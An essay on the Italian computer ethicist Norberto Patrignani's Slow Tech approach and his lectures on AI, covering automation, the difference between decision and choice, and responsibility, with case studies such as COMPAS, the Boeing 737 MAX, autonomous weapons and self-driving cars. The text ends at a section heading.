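# Norberto Patrignani on AI: responsibility, human choice and the limits of automation

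## Patrignani, computer ethics and Slow Tech

Norberto Patrignani is an Italian computer scientist who works in computer ethics, which studies the moral and social questions computing raises. With Diane Whitehouse, a consultant based in Britain, he developed Slow Tech, an approach to designing information and communication technology (ICT) within the limits of people and the planet. Under Slow Tech, ICT should be good, clean and fair, which means roughly that it should serve human needs, do little harm to the environment and respect the workers who make it. Patrignani applied this approach to artificial intelligence in two lectures, in 2019 and 2025. In the 2019 lecture, he called on computer professionals to say what can be automated and what cannot.

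### From Olivetti to computer ethics

Patrignani came to ethics from industry. In 1974 he finished a technical diploma in electronics and joined the research division of Olivetti, the typewriter and computer maker in Ivrea, near Turin, where he worked until 1999. These dates come from the poster for his second lecture, the University of Genoa's *IA e tecnologie conviviali* (2025). *Norberto Patrignani*, a profile from the Information Resources Management Association (IRMA), also lists five years as an analyst with the American research firm META Group, a lectureship at the Catholic University of Milan and expert work for the European Commission.

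His interest in ethics goes back to the Olivetti years. *Automi e persone*, an Italian introduction to the ethics of AI and robotics by Fossa, Schiaffonati and Tamburrini, names him among the Italian researchers who took part in Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, founded in Palo Alto in 1981, from the early 1980s. Patrignani later taught computer ethics at the doctoral school of the Politecnico di Torino and took a doctorate in the subject at Uppsala University in Sweden. His thesis, *Teaching Computer Ethics* (2020), is about how universities can prepare engineers for ethical questions in their own designs. He represents Italy on the technology and society committee of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) and sits on the Committee on Professional Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computer scientists.

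Patrignani continues to refer to Adriano Olivetti, who ran the family firm until his death in 1960. Patrignani's two lectures on AI, *La tecnologia non e' un destino* (2019) ("Technology is not destiny") and *IA e tecnologie conviviali* (2025) ("AI and convivial technologies"), both end with passages from Olivetti's speeches on the purposes an industry should serve besides profit.

### Why design carries responsibility

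Patrignani starts from the American philosopher Deborah Johnson's claim, in her textbook *Computer Ethics* (1985), that technology is not neutral, because technology and society shape each other. If a computer were merely a tool, moral questions would arise only from how people used it. Johnson instead treats computers as socio-technical systems, made up of machines and the people and institutions around them. Designers build their values into the machine, which then changes how other people live. Patrignani's 2010 manifesto, *Počasna tehnologija (Slow Tech)*, gives the example of social networks, which make it quick and simple to consent to sharing personal data but much harder to withdraw that consent. This design favours disclosure even if nobody misuses the network.

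Johnson's idea changed the point at which ethics enters the work. James Moor, another American philosopher, argued in the same year that computers create a "policy vacuum", a set of new possibilities for which society has no rules yet, and that computer ethics should fill it. On that account ethics tends to arrive after the invention. Patrignani and Whitehouse (2015), in *Slow Tech*, observe that studies between 1950 and 1985 concentrated on technologies already in use, and that Johnson's work made it possible to question a system before anyone had built it. Patrignani and Whitehouse (2019), in *Slow Tech*, draw the consequence for engineers: if technology and society shape each other, computer professionals have both the opportunity and the responsibility to question the premises of a design. (The pair's joint papers nearly all bear the title *Slow Tech*, so it is the year that tells them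 apart.)

Johnson's claim implies a duty for engineers only if they have enough say over a design to change it. The Uppsala thesis grants that engineers usually work inside companies, but holds that fundamental design choices come from their skills and professional code. This is plausible for an interface or a data format, but less so for a business model, which managers and investors decide. If society shapes technology, as Johnson claims, then customers and legislators also influence the outcome, and the 2019 paper ends by giving users, providers and policy makers joint responsibility for the direction ICT takes.

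### From a manifesto to "good, clean and fair"

Fossa and colleagues date the Slow Tech movement to 2015, which is too late. Patrignani published the 2010 manifesto alone, in a Slovene journal, and it already took Slow Food as its model, but its three watchwords were different: slower, deeper and sweeter. They come from the Italian politician Alexander Langer, who had reversed the Olympic motto "faster, higher, stronger". Patrignani distinguished the manifesto from the Luddites, the English workers who attacked mechanical looms in 1812, by saying that he questioned the speed of automation and its consequences, not automation itself.

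The manifesto gives the example of a system for monitoring elderly people at home. Engineers may want fast communication between the home and the control centre, but a slower protocol works better because a fast one frustrates someone who moves and speaks slowly. The "deeper" version of the system is based on a detailed picture of what the person can do, and the "sweeter" version has an off switch so that the person can choose to be left alone.

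Patrignani and Whitehouse began their joint work in 2013, when they presented the approach in *Slow Tech* at ETHICOMP, a computer ethics conference, in Kolding, Denmark. The paper took the triad "good, clean and fair" from Slow Food, the movement Carlo Petrini had started in Piedmont in the 1980s against fast food and the loss of local cooking. For Petrini, food should taste good and be of good quality, its production should not harm the environment, and the rights of the farmers who grow it should be respected. More importantly, Patrignani and Whitehouse borrowed the habit of looking at the whole chain, which for a telephone runs from the mine to the scrapheap. The 2015 paper lists earlier writers who had applied "slow technology" or "Slow Tech" to devices for reflection and mental rest, to the social effects of mobile phones and to the fragility of modern products.

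In the 2019 version, good ICT starts from human needs. Patrignani and Whitehouse list many requirements for this criterion, including design teams in which users work alongside engineers and interfaces that people of all abilities can operate. The most definite requirement is privacy by design. Every project should protect personal data from the start, and people should be able to find out what a system holds about them and control what happens to it.

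Clean ICT is environmentally sustainable over its whole life. This requires repairability by design. Manufacturers should build devices that people can repair, and policy makers should set strict rules for new products that nobody can repair or recycle. As part of its evidence for the scale of the problem, the 2019 paper repeats a 2017 forecast that data centres would use a fifth of the world's electricity by 2025. The slides of Patrignani's Genoa lecture put their consumption in that year at 536 terawatt-hours, which is about 2% of the world total. The forecast was therefore about ten times too high, although demand is growing fast.

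Fair ICT concerns people along the supply chain, such as the workers in south-east Asia who assemble devices and the miners in Africa who dig out the minerals. It requires industry, users and policy makers to consider these workers' conditions and human rights whenever a new generation of devices comes to market. This requirement is looser than repairability because the paper specifies no wage, working hours or inspection that would satisfy it.

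The boundaries between the criteria have also changed. In 2013 open software and open hardware counted as part of fair ICT, because closed products keep the benefits of innovation with their owner. By 2019 openness was part of good ICT. Which label it falls under matters little, but the change suggests that the three words group a range of concerns more than they define separate tests.

The clearest example of how Patrignani and Whitehouse apply these criteria is a hospital robot in their 2013 paper, APOTECAchemo, from the Italian company Loccioni. Its arm measures out drugs for chemotherapy. When staff do this by hand, they can seriously harm patients by getting the dose wrong, and they expose themselves to substances that cause cancer. Patrignani and Whitehouse judge the robot good because it protects patients and nurses, who also took part in its design. Slow Tech is therefore compatible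 with automating a skilled task. The other two verdicts rest on weaker evidence. They call the robot clean because its maker has won awards for innovation and environmental care, and fair because the maker has a strong sense of social responsibility. This evidence concerns the company's reputation and doesn't show how much energy the robot uses or who made its parts.

### A compass without a ranking

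Patrignani and Whitehouse keep returning to their 2014 definition in *Slow Tech*, which proposed "a new starting point for systems design" based on a long-term view of a technology's social value, environmental impact and fairness to workers. They call Slow Tech a heuristic compass, a rule of thumb that gives designers a direction but leaves the route to them and doesn't guarantee an answer. In practice, the designer asks whether the technology is good, clean and fair.

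The 2013 paper warns against treating Slow Tech as a "pure, formal checklist", and the 2019 paper, following the biologist Francisco Varela, argues that ethics should be a practised skill of reflection instead of an abstract set of rules. This approach has some merit, because designers meet situations that no list covers, and a firm that has ticked every box may well stop thinking.

Slow Tech gives no rule for choosing between its three aims, good, clean and fair ICT, when they conflict. A health service, for example, might have to choose between two systems for watching over frail patients at home. One keeps all the data on a device in each house, which protects privacy but takes thousands of extra machines. The other sends the data to a shared data centre, which needs less hardware but exposes more of the patients' lives. The first is better by the standard of good ICT, and the second is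 perhaps better by the standard of clean ICT. The thesis says that a technology has to meet all three aims, but this only helps if some option does. If none does, the designer needs to know how much of one aim to give up for another. The 2015 paper says only that, because the three values are adapted from Slow Food, they do not stand at the top of any larger hierarchy of values.

Patrignani and Whitehouse could answer that weighing is a matter for the people affected, and much of their 2015 work tries to involve those people. In that year's roadmap paper, they diagram the network of ICT stakeholders and propose actions for most of them. Universities would teach the social and ethical implications of computing. Vendors would check their suppliers and design hardware for recycling, while cloud providers would use standard data formats so that customers can leave. Countries that receive electronic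 waste would press for international controls on it. The diagram includes future generations, but Patrignani and Whitehouse deliberately left out commercial shareholders. This omission is odd, because they blame shareholders at least partly for the industry's short-termism in the same paper, and a plan to change the industry has to deal with those who can block it.

Patrignani and Whitehouse wanted to derive a checklist from the roadmap, and eventually perhaps standards and certification, despite the 2013 warning. They suggest it might cover where the raw materials come from, how suppliers treat their workers, what contracts software developers have, how much power the data centres use and where old devices end up. But they state that nobody had yet turned the list of actions into a timed sequence of steps with compliance tests. Their sample items also cover only clean and fair ICT, leaving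 out good ICT, the criterion most relevant to whether a machine should take over a human judgement.

Patrignani and Whitehouse's *Slow tech* (2015), a companion paper published the same year in *Information Technology & People*, proposes Slow Tech as a bridge between computer ethics, which addresses professionals, and business ethics, which addresses companies. The link is sensible, since an engineer can do little against an employer's strategy. The paper uses three case studies to illustrate the difficulties companies face, and calls for further study in corporate settings. The 2020 thesis returns to the classroom, with the stakeholder network and the three questions as teaching tools. Patrignani reports "interesting results" from his own courses in Turin, which is encouraging but doesn't show that engineers trained this way go on to build different systems.

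### "Machines calibrated with (much) data"

Patrignani avoids the usual name for AI. The abstract of the 2019 lecture refers to so-called "intelligence", with the word in quotation marks, and in the 2025 lecture he prefers *macchine calibrate con (tanti) dati*, machines calibrated with (a lot of) data. The phrase describes machine learning, in which a program's rules are fitted to examples.

To build a program that recognises dogs in photographs, a traditional programmer writes rules for the computer to apply. In machine learning, the engineer starts with a general formula that contains a great many adjustable numbers. The system works through photographs that people have already labelled, compares its answer with each label and changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, it looks for the numbers *w* that minimise the total difference between its output *f*(*x*, *w*) and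 the known answer *y* over all the examples. In his slides, Patrignani calls this phase calibration and traces the idea of correcting by feedback to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's cybernetics of the 1940s. Once the numbers are fixed, the program applies them to new photographs, which he calls calculation. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns from text in much the same way. It builds what Patrignani describes as a statistical representation of the world and uses it to produce new content from a short instruction.

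The name is useful because it reminds listeners that the rules depend on the examples, so a gap in the data becomes a gap in the program. It also draws attention to the people who supply the data. According to the Genoa slides, 49,000 paid workers labelled by hand the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection that helped to start the present wave of AI. But the name doesn't settle how capable such a machine is. "Calibrated" describes how the program was made, and a program made by fitting numbers to examples may be weak or very strong.

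### Reading the lectures

The joint papers cover ICT in general and contain little about AI. The main sources for Patrignani's views on AI are the slides of the two lectures, in Milan on 14 November 2019 (35 slides) and Genoa on 15 December 2025 (54 slides). The slides are good evidence of his themes and vocabulary, but the short prose abstract for each lecture is the safest guide to what he himself holds. In the Genoa abstract, for instance, he states that centralised AI in the hands of the largest technology companies is unsustainable.

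Much of the rest consists of pictures and quotations, and Patrignani doesn't necessarily agree with everything he quotes. One Genoa slide quotes the physicist David Gross as saying that AI computes the most probable answer without seeking the truth, which fits Patrignani's own distrust of the word "intelligence". Another quotes the investor Peter Thiel calling AI a military technology at its core, a view Patrignani is probably presenting rather than endorsing. The slides' source credits also need checking. One slide attributes four ethical principles for AI to a European Commission communication of April 2018, but they come from guidelines that the Commission's expert group published a year later.

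Slides are weakest as a record of argument. In the Milan deck, Patrignani asserts that AI systems must support humans in their choices, but he gives few of the steps that would lead a sceptic to that conclusion, and any qualifications he added aloud are missing. The University of Genoa (2025) put a video of his Genoa lecture on its YouTube channel, so for that talk readers can also hear what he said.

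## Decision and choice: what should not be automated

In his Milan lecture, Patrignani argues that data give an imperfect picture of reality, and that correlations in them suggest hypotheses without establishing causes. Organisations nevertheless, he says, treat forecasts as predictions and predictions as instructions, and so hand their choices to machines. He objects that choosing takes judgement, which is different from calculation. He concludes that computer professionals have a duty to say what machines can and can't take over.

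### From patterns to causes

Patrignani defines data as measurements of an object or event, recorded in an agreed code. Whatever doesn't fit the code is lost. He lists four kinds of error. The first comes from broken equipment and human mistakes. The second comes from skewed samples, as when an analyst studies public opinion through Twitter, which most people don't use. The third comes from measuring the wrong thing, as when an employer looks for the best candidates by counting degrees from top universities. The fourth comes from leaving whole populations out of a dataset.

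The Italian philosopher Cristiano Calì (2022), in *Algoritmi e processo decisionale*, describes a case that fits this list. The delivery company Deliveroo rated its riders with an algorithm that treated those who stayed away for trivial reasons the same as those who lost an order through a cancellation. A labour court in Bologna found the algorithm discriminatory. But human managers work from incomplete records too, so imperfect data is a reason for care with any decision, automated or not.

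Patrignani next argues that a correlation suggests a hypothesis, which an experiment must then test. His example is the cholera outbreak of 1854 in Soho, London, where the physician John Snow compared a map of the deaths with a map of the water pumps. The deaths clustered around the pump in Broad Street. This didn't establish the cause, because foul air, which most doctors blamed, could also have produced a cluster. Snow had suspected water since 1849, and in his 1855 book on cholera he relied heavily on exceptions to the pattern. Workers at a brewery near the pump drank beer and escaped the disease, while a woman in Hampstead, miles away, had the pump's water brought to her and died. In south London he compared the customers of two water companies, who often lived in the same streets. Deaths were about eight times as frequent in houses whose supplier drew its water from a sewage-polluted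 stretch of the Thames.

The parish took the handle off the Broad Street pump before Snow drew his famous map, even though its officials doubted his theory. They had good reason to act on a suspicion, since closing the pump meant a longer walk for residents and leaving it open might kill them.

Patrignani's modern example stops much earlier, at the discovery of a pattern. In 2015 Li Li and colleagues published a study in *Science Translational Medicine* based on the medical records and genetic data of 11,210 people. They linked patients with similar records in a network and found three subgroups of type 2 diabetes. The first had mostly kidney and eye damage, the second cancer and heart disease, and the third heart disease, neurological disease, allergies and HIV infection. The pattern has several possible causes. The subgroups may differ biologically, but some HIV drugs raise blood sugar,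 and a hospital's records depend partly on who goes there. Researchers would have to look for the same groups in other patients and then test the competing explanations.

Whether a doctor needs to know the cause depends on what the doctor plans to do. If the pattern holds in new patients, a clinic can examine the eyes and kidneys of the first subgroup more often without knowing why they fail. But to change the treatment, a doctor needs to know what effect the change will have. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, records give P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of an outcome *Y* among people who happen to have *X*. A doctor who prescribes *X* needs P(*Y* | do(*X*)), the probability of *Y* when somebody brings *X* about. The two can differ widely, for instance when doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients. Patrignani's contrast between correlation and cause therefore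 rules out fewer uses of AI than his slides suggest.

The warning was also familiar to Italian managers. In *Promesse e limiti della tecnologia* (Harvard Business Review Italia, 2019), the consultant Andrea Granelli repeats that big data explain correlations but not causes, and he advises companies to study a few customers closely as well. The article was part of a supplement to which Patrignani contributed in the month of his lecture.

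### From forecast to prescription

In both lectures Patrignani warns of what he calls an epistemological subsidence, like the ground giving way under a building. In Genoa he explained it through the origins of three words. A forecast estimates how something will be. A prediction, literally "saying beforehand", is closer to prophecy. A prescription, literally "writing beforehand", is an order, like a doctor's. At each step the statement gains authority although the data stay the same. In Milan he described the last step as the automation of choices.

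COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, shows how this can happen. Its score is a forecast based on other people's records, but when a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis in 2013, it treated the score as a statement about him and considered it in his sentence. Calì points out that the formula is a trade secret. He also cites the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, which he also cites, found the program no more reliable than volunteers recruited online.

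A forecast leads to an action only through some rule, so the subsidence isn't inevitable. Suppose that *p* is the probability that a patient is ill, *a* the harm of treating a healthy person and *b* the harm of leaving a sick one untreated. Treatment does less expected harm when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, that is, when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If missing the illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy person, the doctor should treat every patient whose risk is above 10%. A machine can estimate *p* and make the comparison, but medical records alone don't settle how bad each error is, so somebody has to supply the ratio of *b* to *a*. Patrignani's complaint is strongest when a software company sets that ratio without the doctor or the patient knowing.

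Patrignani's Milan slides also contain an unintended example of a forecast that deserved less trust. The physicist Mario Rasetti projected that the world's data, which took a year to double in 2018, would double every 12 hours by 2025. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five days.

### Weizenbaum's distinction

Patrignani takes the contrast between decision and choice from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1966 Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist using simple word matching, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He published the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. On Patrignani's slides, deciding is "a computational activity, something that can ultimately be programmed", while choosing is "the product of judgment, not calculation" and makes us human.

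These may not be Weizenbaum's own words, because they are nearly identical to Just Tech's summary of his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In *Judging Computation*, the digital humanities scholar David Berry (2024) quotes the book itself, where Weizenbaum contrasts judgement with calculation. Weizenbaum writes that when computers reach a result by logic alone, "judgment" is the wrong word for it. He calls the result "a determined calculation" with only one possible outcome.

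People, too, can calculate when they ought to judge. Berry (2023) shows in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum borrowed this point from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that American policy makers "did not judge" but "calculated". The University of St Andrews lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* retell an example from Weizenbaum's book of the same name. Scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam didn't think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed widespread use of landmines instead. They solved a technical problem but avoided the choice. Patrignani tends to assign decisions to machines and choices to people, but an official who follows a score without thinking about it is also not making a choice.

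At the end of the Milan lecture, Patrignani calls on computer professionals to say what can and cannot (*può* and *non può*) be automated. The Italian verb means both "can" and "may", so he could mean that machines are unable to choose, or that people ought not to hand over their choices even to machines that could make them well.

### Are machines unable to choose?

Patrignani gives one reason to think so in the Milan slides. He holds that knowledge depends on experience, that experience needs a human body, and that only a human can be the subject of knowledge. In Genoa he added a long quotation from David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. It came from the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* of December 2024. Gross holds that science rests on observing, forming hypotheses, verifying and replicating, and that AI does not observe, verify or replicate but only draws on existing data.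 He calls this an insurmountable limit that separates AI from physics.

The history of the board game Go counts against the last point. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the Google subsidiary DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. In Harvard Business Review Italia, Granelli calls the victory important because Go requires intuition and creativity as well as logic. The first versions of AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, which fits Gross's description. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented that October, started with only the rules and learned by trial and error, playing millions of games against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated another champion, Lee Sedol.

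Go is an artificial world with fixed rules, but AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, works on a problem from nature, predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Patrignani himself cites it in the Genoa slides. In a 2020 contest, the organisers compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and many of the predictions were about as accurate as the experiments. AlphaFold had learned from thousands of known structures, but not from these.

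Both tasks had a clear test of success, however. The rules of Go determine who has won, and a laboratory can compare a predicted protein structure with the real one. Much of science is finding a question worth asking and a way to test the answer, and DeepMind's researchers had done that before either program started.

Some of Gross's criticism therefore still applies to AlphaFold. People ran the experiments that supplied its data, and other people ran the experiments that showed its predictions were right. But this is how scientists divided the work in one project, so it does not justify the word "insurmountable".

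Patrignani may not accept such a limit himself. In Genoa he described a machine that reasons from a pattern to a cause when it diagnoses a faulty engine. It correlates the engine's vibrations, its noise and a misfire, then searches a model of the engine for a component whose failure would explain all three, and identifies the injector of the third cylinder.

None of these machines made a choice in Weizenbaum's sense, since each worked on a problem with a known standard of success. But it is hard to say what would count as a machine choosing. If everything a computer does is calculation, machines can't choose by definition. No experiment could then prove otherwise, and a hospital couldn't use the definition to judge how well a machine would do a job. Patrignani's definition of knowledge has the same defect. If calculation instead means a process with only one possible outcome, chatbots don't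 fit, because they usually pick their words partly at random. Randomness isn't judgement, but Weizenbaum's description no longer separates randomness from judgement. Calì quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's view that algorithms may come to surpass the average person even in ethics. This is speculation, but a lasting rule about automation shouldn't depend on it being false.

### Relying on what nobody understands

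In Genoa Patrignani compared chatbots with early steam engines. He dates James Watt's engine to 1788, 36 years before the French engineer Sadi Carnot explained how and why such machines worked. Until then they were "empirical artefacts", which people built and used without a theory. The gap was actually longer, since Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712 and physicists put Carnot's theory on a sound footing only around 1850.

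The comparison with steam engines gives reasons both for and against relying on chatbots. Some boilers exploded, but people got a century of useful work from engines they couldn't explain, and those engines led Carnot to his theory. He gave engineers a limit they couldn't have found by trial and error. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature *T*<sub>h</sub> and gives it off at *T*<sub>c</sub> can turn at most a fraction 1 − *T*<sub>c</sub>/*T*<sub>h</sub> of that heat into work, however well built it is. Nobody has a comparable law for predicting which questions chatbots will get wrong. An engine also does the same job every day, so its owner can learn its faults by running it, while people keep asking chatbots things that their makers never tested.

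Weizenbaum had a similar worry about large programs, though he argues in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation* that even a huge computer system can be comprehensible if it is a model of a robust theory. According to the University of St Andrews' *What computers shouldn't do*, he would keep matters such as law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning from computers, partly because large AI programs are incomprehensible. The lecturer uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Somebody may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move against Garry Kasparov.

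Understanding how a program reached a result matters less when people can check the result separately. Biologists can rely on a structure from AlphaFold once an experiment has confirmed it. There is no comparable check on a prison sentence or a psychiatric judgement, so the person concerned depends on the reasons given for it. Human reasons aren't always reliable, and Calì cites experiments in which people unknowingly made up explanations for what they had done. But when a judge gives a bad reason, the defendant can at least appeal against it.

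### Should people delegate choices to able machines?

Weizenbaum's main objection was moral. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, took the book to be about the immorality of giving computers "tasks that ought to be done only by humans". In a passage that appears in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may be correct. He objects that they would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". For him, the limits on using computers are a matter of "oughts", so a machine's ability to beat every human at Go doesn't count against his argument.

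Weizenbaum has two reasons for this, and better AI would affect only the first. In the same passage, he argues that people ought not "now" to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody can "now" make computers wise. Wiser machines would remove that objection. His second reason, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*, is that a computer's intelligence, however great, must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns". For example, a computer used to sentence people has never had a life that prison could interrupt.

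This second ground is plausible for only some tasks. A patient may sensibly prefer a machine that diagnoses correctly more often, however alien it is, and Patrignani and Whitehouse themselves approve of a robot that measures out chemotherapy. A convicted person has a stronger objection to being sentenced by a machine, because a sentence is meant to express a community's judgement of what somebody did, and no member of the community has made that judgement. The case against delegation is therefore stronger when the value of an outcome depends on who reached it and why than when people only want the right answer.

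Patrignani asks computer professionals to decide what should not be automated. They are well placed to say how often a system fails and whom it harms, but their training gives them no special authority over whether a court should use it. One of his own slides, based on the work of the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, lists architecture, which includes software, alongside law, the market and education as forces that shape behaviour, and programmers control only the software. Patrignani also remarks that "the choice between choosing and deciding is not a decision", which presumably means that no algorithm can settle what to leave to algorithms. This is reasonable, since a program that sorted tasks would need a standard and somebody would have to choose it, but the remark doesn't provide that standard.

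Calì sets Weizenbaum's distinction aside and treats choice as the act of will that concludes a decision. A person weighs the options and then chooses, whereas for an algorithm the weighing is already the choice. This makes it harder to separate helping people choose from choosing for them. When Netflix selects 30 films out of thousands, the viewer still picks one, but from a list the algorithm made. Patrignani's demand that AI systems "support humans in their choices" is too loose, because a system that supports a choice can already have made most of it.

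Calì finds a more practical test in the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Under this test, people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may give up control where reasons such as effectiveness outweigh the loss, but they must be able to take it back. Film recommendations pass easily. Sentencing by machine does badly because a court that withdraws the program still can't give back the years a prisoner has served. In another of Patrignani's examples, the Boeing 737 MAX, the pilots ran out of time to take back control.

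Skills can disappear as well. Calì notes that people who constantly use satellite navigation lose some of their sense of direction. A hospital that lets a machine measure out drugs could return the work to its staff only if it had paid them to keep practising.

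## Who answers for an autonomous system

Taken together, Patrignani's statements imply that the people who design, sell, regulate and use an automated system answer for what it does, and that the machine does not. Neither of his lectures on AI sets out a theory of who is to blame when such a system causes harm. In Milan he objected that companies offer AI systems as an alternative to human choices, when the systems ought to support those choices. His model was the cobot, or collaborative robot, which its inventors designed in the 1990s so that a worker supplied the force and the machine only guided the movement. In a 2019 paper, he and Whitehouse held users, providers and policy makers jointly responsible for the direction of computing.

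### Rules for finding somebody responsible

In Milan, Patrignani drew on principles from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers that published guidance on autonomous systems in 2019. Its accountability principle calls for "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made". Under its competence principle, makers must specify what operators need to know, and operators must have that knowledge.

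The rationale for a decision doesn't identify who is responsible for it. A bank could publish the exact reasons its software refused a loan and still not tell the customer whom to complain to. In Genoa, Patrignani added a rule that addresses this problem, from the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale's book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), which says that AI systems must always indicate who created, controls and owns them. Pasquale's other laws say that such systems should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not counterfeit humanity and should not intensify arms races. His laws are meant for the people who make and run the systems, whereas Isaac Asimov's three laws of 1942, which Patrignani also showed, are instructions to the robot.

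The third rule, that the body responsible for a decision must be identifiable, is among the EU principles that Patrignani wrongly credits to a Commission communication. It comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, where it falls under fairness and is meant to let people contest a decision and obtain redress, a purpose the slide omits. The wrong citation also makes the rule look more official than it was, since the guidelines were voluntary advice from outside experts.

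### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Turin metro

The Milan slides show two automated transport systems in succession, Turin's metro of 2006 and the flight software of the Boeing 737 MAX. Patrignani put no comment beside either picture, so any lesson from the pairing is an inference.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. The plane carried two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS could start again five seconds later. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and their training.

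A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on a Lion Air jet, and on 29 October 2018 its readings were about 21 degrees too high. MCAS forced the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing then reminded airlines how to switch off the motor that moved the tail. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand. All 157 people on board died.

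Indonesia's accident investigators listed nine contributing factors in their final report, including the single sensor, the gap in the manual, the repair shop's error and an incomplete entry in Lion Air's maintenance log. By international agreement, such investigators identify causes but do not assign blame. In 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing's engineers, its managers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane. The committee also found that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a faulty MCAS within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

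In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged one person, the pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him. Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims. It had already dismissed its chief executive, who left with benefits worth about $62 million. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against the company at the government's request.

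MCAS wasn't AI in any modern sense, because it followed a short rule its programmers had written. Everyone knew who had made the plane, so Pasquale's naming rule would have prevented nothing. The IEEE's competence principle fits the case much better, because Boeing had not told pilots what they needed to know.

Turin's metro has carried passengers without drivers since February 2006. Its trains run on a closed track, doors on the platforms keep people off the rails, and staff watch from a control room. If something goes wrong, a train can usually stop and wait for help, whereas a plane has to keep flying. Boeing's plane was more dangerous than the driverless metro even though it had two trained pilots, which suggests that safety doesn't always require a person at the controls. The metro's designers had removed most situations in which a driver would need to step in, while Boeing relied on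 pilots to step in when an automated system went wrong, without telling them about that system.

### Autonomous weapons

In Genoa, Patrignani asked whether a machine is capable of deciding if someone lives or dies, a question from *Immoral Code*, a 2022 film by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. He presented autonomous weapons and companion chatbots as two results of a desperate attempt to make money from existing AI.

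The same slides mention the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. In 2021 a panel of United Nations experts listed it among weapons that had pursued retreating fighters in Libya and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't say whether the drone had killed anyone on its own, and the manufacturer said an operator has to select the target.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic argument against autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that a just war requires that somebody can answer for an unlawful killing. If a weapon picks its own targets, its programmers could not foresee the choice, its commander did not make it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons. But a commander who releases a weapon knowing that nobody can predict whom it will attack has already acted recklessly, and a court can punish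 recklessness. The argument therefore supports a strict duty of care for commanders better than it supports the claim that nobody could be responsible.

Speed is a harder problem. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, gives the example of missile defences, where an attack may leave no time for a human decision, and asks whether societies should build such systems at all. The answer can reasonably depend on the target. A ship's defences shoot at incoming missiles, and a person can decide beforehand to switch them on in a small area for a short time. A drone that searches a town for fighters has to tell them apart from civilians, and a general permission given that morning doesn't settle whether a particular person is a fighter.

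### Self-driving cars

Patrignani illustrated the ethics of self-driving cars with an "ethics knob", putting a question mark after the name. The Italian legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor had proposed such a knob in 2017 to let passengers set how much the car should value their own lives against other people's. Patrignani's version has four settings: off, relativism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and consequentialism (judging acts by their results).

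The knob leaves the choice with a person, as Patrignani wants, and makes that person responsible. But pedestrians have no say in the setting. Engineers still decide what each setting means, and a buyer who turns the knob to "deontology" has little idea what the car will do in a crash.

In his next example, which he credits to the Italian philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, a car must hit one of two cyclists. Hitting the one with a helmet would do less damage, but if cars followed that rule, cyclists would have a reason to stop wearing helmets.

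If such dilemmas arise *d* times a year and a helmet reduces the harm of any accident by *s*, the rule prevents *ds* of harm a year. If the rule also leads *n* cyclists to give up their helmets, and each has a probability *q* of an ordinary accident in a year, it adds *nqs* of harm. It therefore does more harm than good whenever *nq* is greater than *d*. For example, if 10,000 cyclists gave up their helmets and 1% of them had an accident each year, cars would have to face the dilemma 100 times a year for the rule to prevent as much harm as it causes.

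A consequentialist who counts all the consequences would probably reject the rule too, so the example is really an objection to calculating harm one crash at a time. An engineer programming a single car could easily miss the effect on helmet use. A regulator is better placed to see it, which supports Patrignani's view that responsibility doesn't end with the designers.

### The responsibility gap

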